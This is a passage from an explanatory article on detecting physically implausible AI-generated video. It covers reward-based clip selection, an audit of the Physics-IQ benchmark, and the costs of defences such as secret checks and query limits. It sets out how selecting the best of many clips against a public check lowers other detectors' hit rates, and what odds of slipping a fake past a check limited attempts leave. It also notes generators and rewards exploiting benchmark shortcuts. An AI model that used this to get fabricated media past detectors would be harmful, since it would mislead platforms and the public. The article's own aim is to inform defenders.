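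Yuan and colleagues also used VideoPhy, a set of text prompts, with a multimodal model judging the resulting videos. Selecting the best of eight MAGI-1 clips raised the share that passed on physics from 25.0% to 32.8% but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54.4% to 45.3%. V-JEPA never receives the text, so it can score a smooth clip of the wrong scene above a clip of the right one. Depending on how one counts ties, human judges preferred the physics of the selected and guided MAGI-1 clips to that of ordinary ones in 55% or 59% of comparisons on Physics-IQ, and in 59% or 70% on VideoPhy.

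Other teams report similarly mixed results. *EgoForge* (2026), which presents a generator of first-person videos, reports that training on its reward improved four measures that were not part of the reward, including one of motion error, which fell by 27%. Blind human ratings also improved. Internò and colleagues found that as the Physics-IQ score rose, general picture quality stayed the same but the amount of movement fell. They attribute the fall to the loss of spurious movement, which is plausible, but a generator that moved things less overall would produce the same pattern.

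Companies and researchers now use Physics-IQ to guide the development of their models, so Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Physics-IQ Verified*. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After corrections, the ranking of six generators changed considerably. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, and its score fell most when the auditors removed the unrelated movement, so part of its lead had nothing to do with physics. The WMReward scores come from the original version, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain after the corrections.

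As long as something blocks the shortcuts, the improvement is probably real but smaller than the optimised score suggests. This helps people who make videos, but it may also weaken detectors, even ones nobody has targeted.

### What selection does to a detection rate

A simple model shows how much using one check to select clips can weaken another. Suppose two checks each flag 60% of a generator's ordinary clips and 10% of genuine ones. Someone makes 16 clips and keeps the one that scores as least suspicious on the first check, which is public. The second check plays no part in the choice. If the two suspicion scores follow bell curves, how often the second check flags the chosen clip depends on the correlation between the scores.

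| Correlation between the checks | Selected clips that the second check flags | A flag from it multiplies the odds of fabrication by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 39% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 0.6 |
| 1 (the same check) | 0.03% | 0.003 |

Genuine clips don't go through this selection, so the false-positive rate stays at 10% whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, the detector flags generated clips less often than genuine ones, so a flag is evidence that a clip is genuine. The true correlation between V-JEPA's surprise and a detector such as PIVOT is unknown. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their clips looked better, but not whether they were harder to detect. The correlation could be negative for some checks. Clips selected using V-JEPA's surprise matched their prompts less well, so a check that compares a video with its caption might catch more of them.

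All of this can happen without an adaptive adversary. If a company builds best-of-16 selection into its product, every user gets selected clips, including those who have never heard of the check. PIVOT's 56% detection rate applies to Veo 3.1 Fast and Seedance 2.0 as they were when its developers made the test clips. A later version trained or filtered on similar constraints would need a new measurement.

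### What defenders can do, and what it costs

Keeping the checks private stops people from optimising against them directly. Choosing them at random gives weaker protection. Suppose a platform has 20 constraints, and a fake breaks five of them. If the platform always tests the same three, and everyone knows which, the maker can fix those and pass. If it draws three at random for each clip, it has a 60% chance of testing at least one that the fake breaks.

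Honest people bear part of the burden. The same clip could pass one day and fail the next. Someone whose genuine video is flagged by a secret check can't see what to dispute, and outsiders can't measure the check's false-positive rate. Secrecy also protects a check only to the extent that it differs from public ones. If it correlates strongly with a public check, the table above applies to it too.

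A generator gains less from any one shortcut when its reward combines many constraints. In a test of EgoForge's reward, a static video that repeated the picture it was supposed to end on scored 0.82 for matching that picture but only 0.21 for showing causes and effects in order. Its combined reward was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated clips. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) builds its reward from 4 to 12 questions per scene, with three models voting on each video. In *PhyMotion* (2026), which rewards realistic human movement, training on any single component of the reward gave a worse overall result than training on all of them.

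Adding constraints also causes more false alarms, as in the tests on medical data, but requiring several failures before flagging a clip lets through fakes with a single fault. The constraints have to be varied as well as numerous. When Internò and colleagues combined four image models, the AUC on IntPhys2 rose from at most 0.61 for a single model to as much as 0.82. But the measures from all four models come out the same when a video runs backwards, so reversed footage of a breaking glass, with the pieces leaping back together, would score as well as the original.

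Outside records are much harder to optimise against. Even with the best selection method, MAGI-1 stayed well short of 100 on Physics-IQ, because a generator can't reproduce the details of an event it hasn't been shown. A second bystander's video of the same collapse, or a hospital's own patient files, also gives a checker details the generator hasn't seen. But finding and comparing records takes time and money, and for a burst pipe in a village there may be no record.

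Limiting queries makes selection harder, because picking the best of 16 attempts takes 16 scores. But limits help only if the check is already good. If the check has a 60% chance of flagging each attempt, independently of the others, someone with three tries has a 78% chance of getting a clip through. If it flags 95%, that falls to 14%, but it is 56% with 16 tries. Returning a verdict without a score also makes it harder to rank the attempts. Hiding the model's internals would achieve less, because that mainly prevents guidance, which added little in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

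A newsroom checking hundreds of clips during a hurricane would run into the same query limits, so a platform would have to give trusted users more queries and keep their accounts from being shared or stolen. The limits also protect a check only if it runs on the defender's servers. V-JEPA 2 is openly available, so anyone can run it on their own machine as often as they like.
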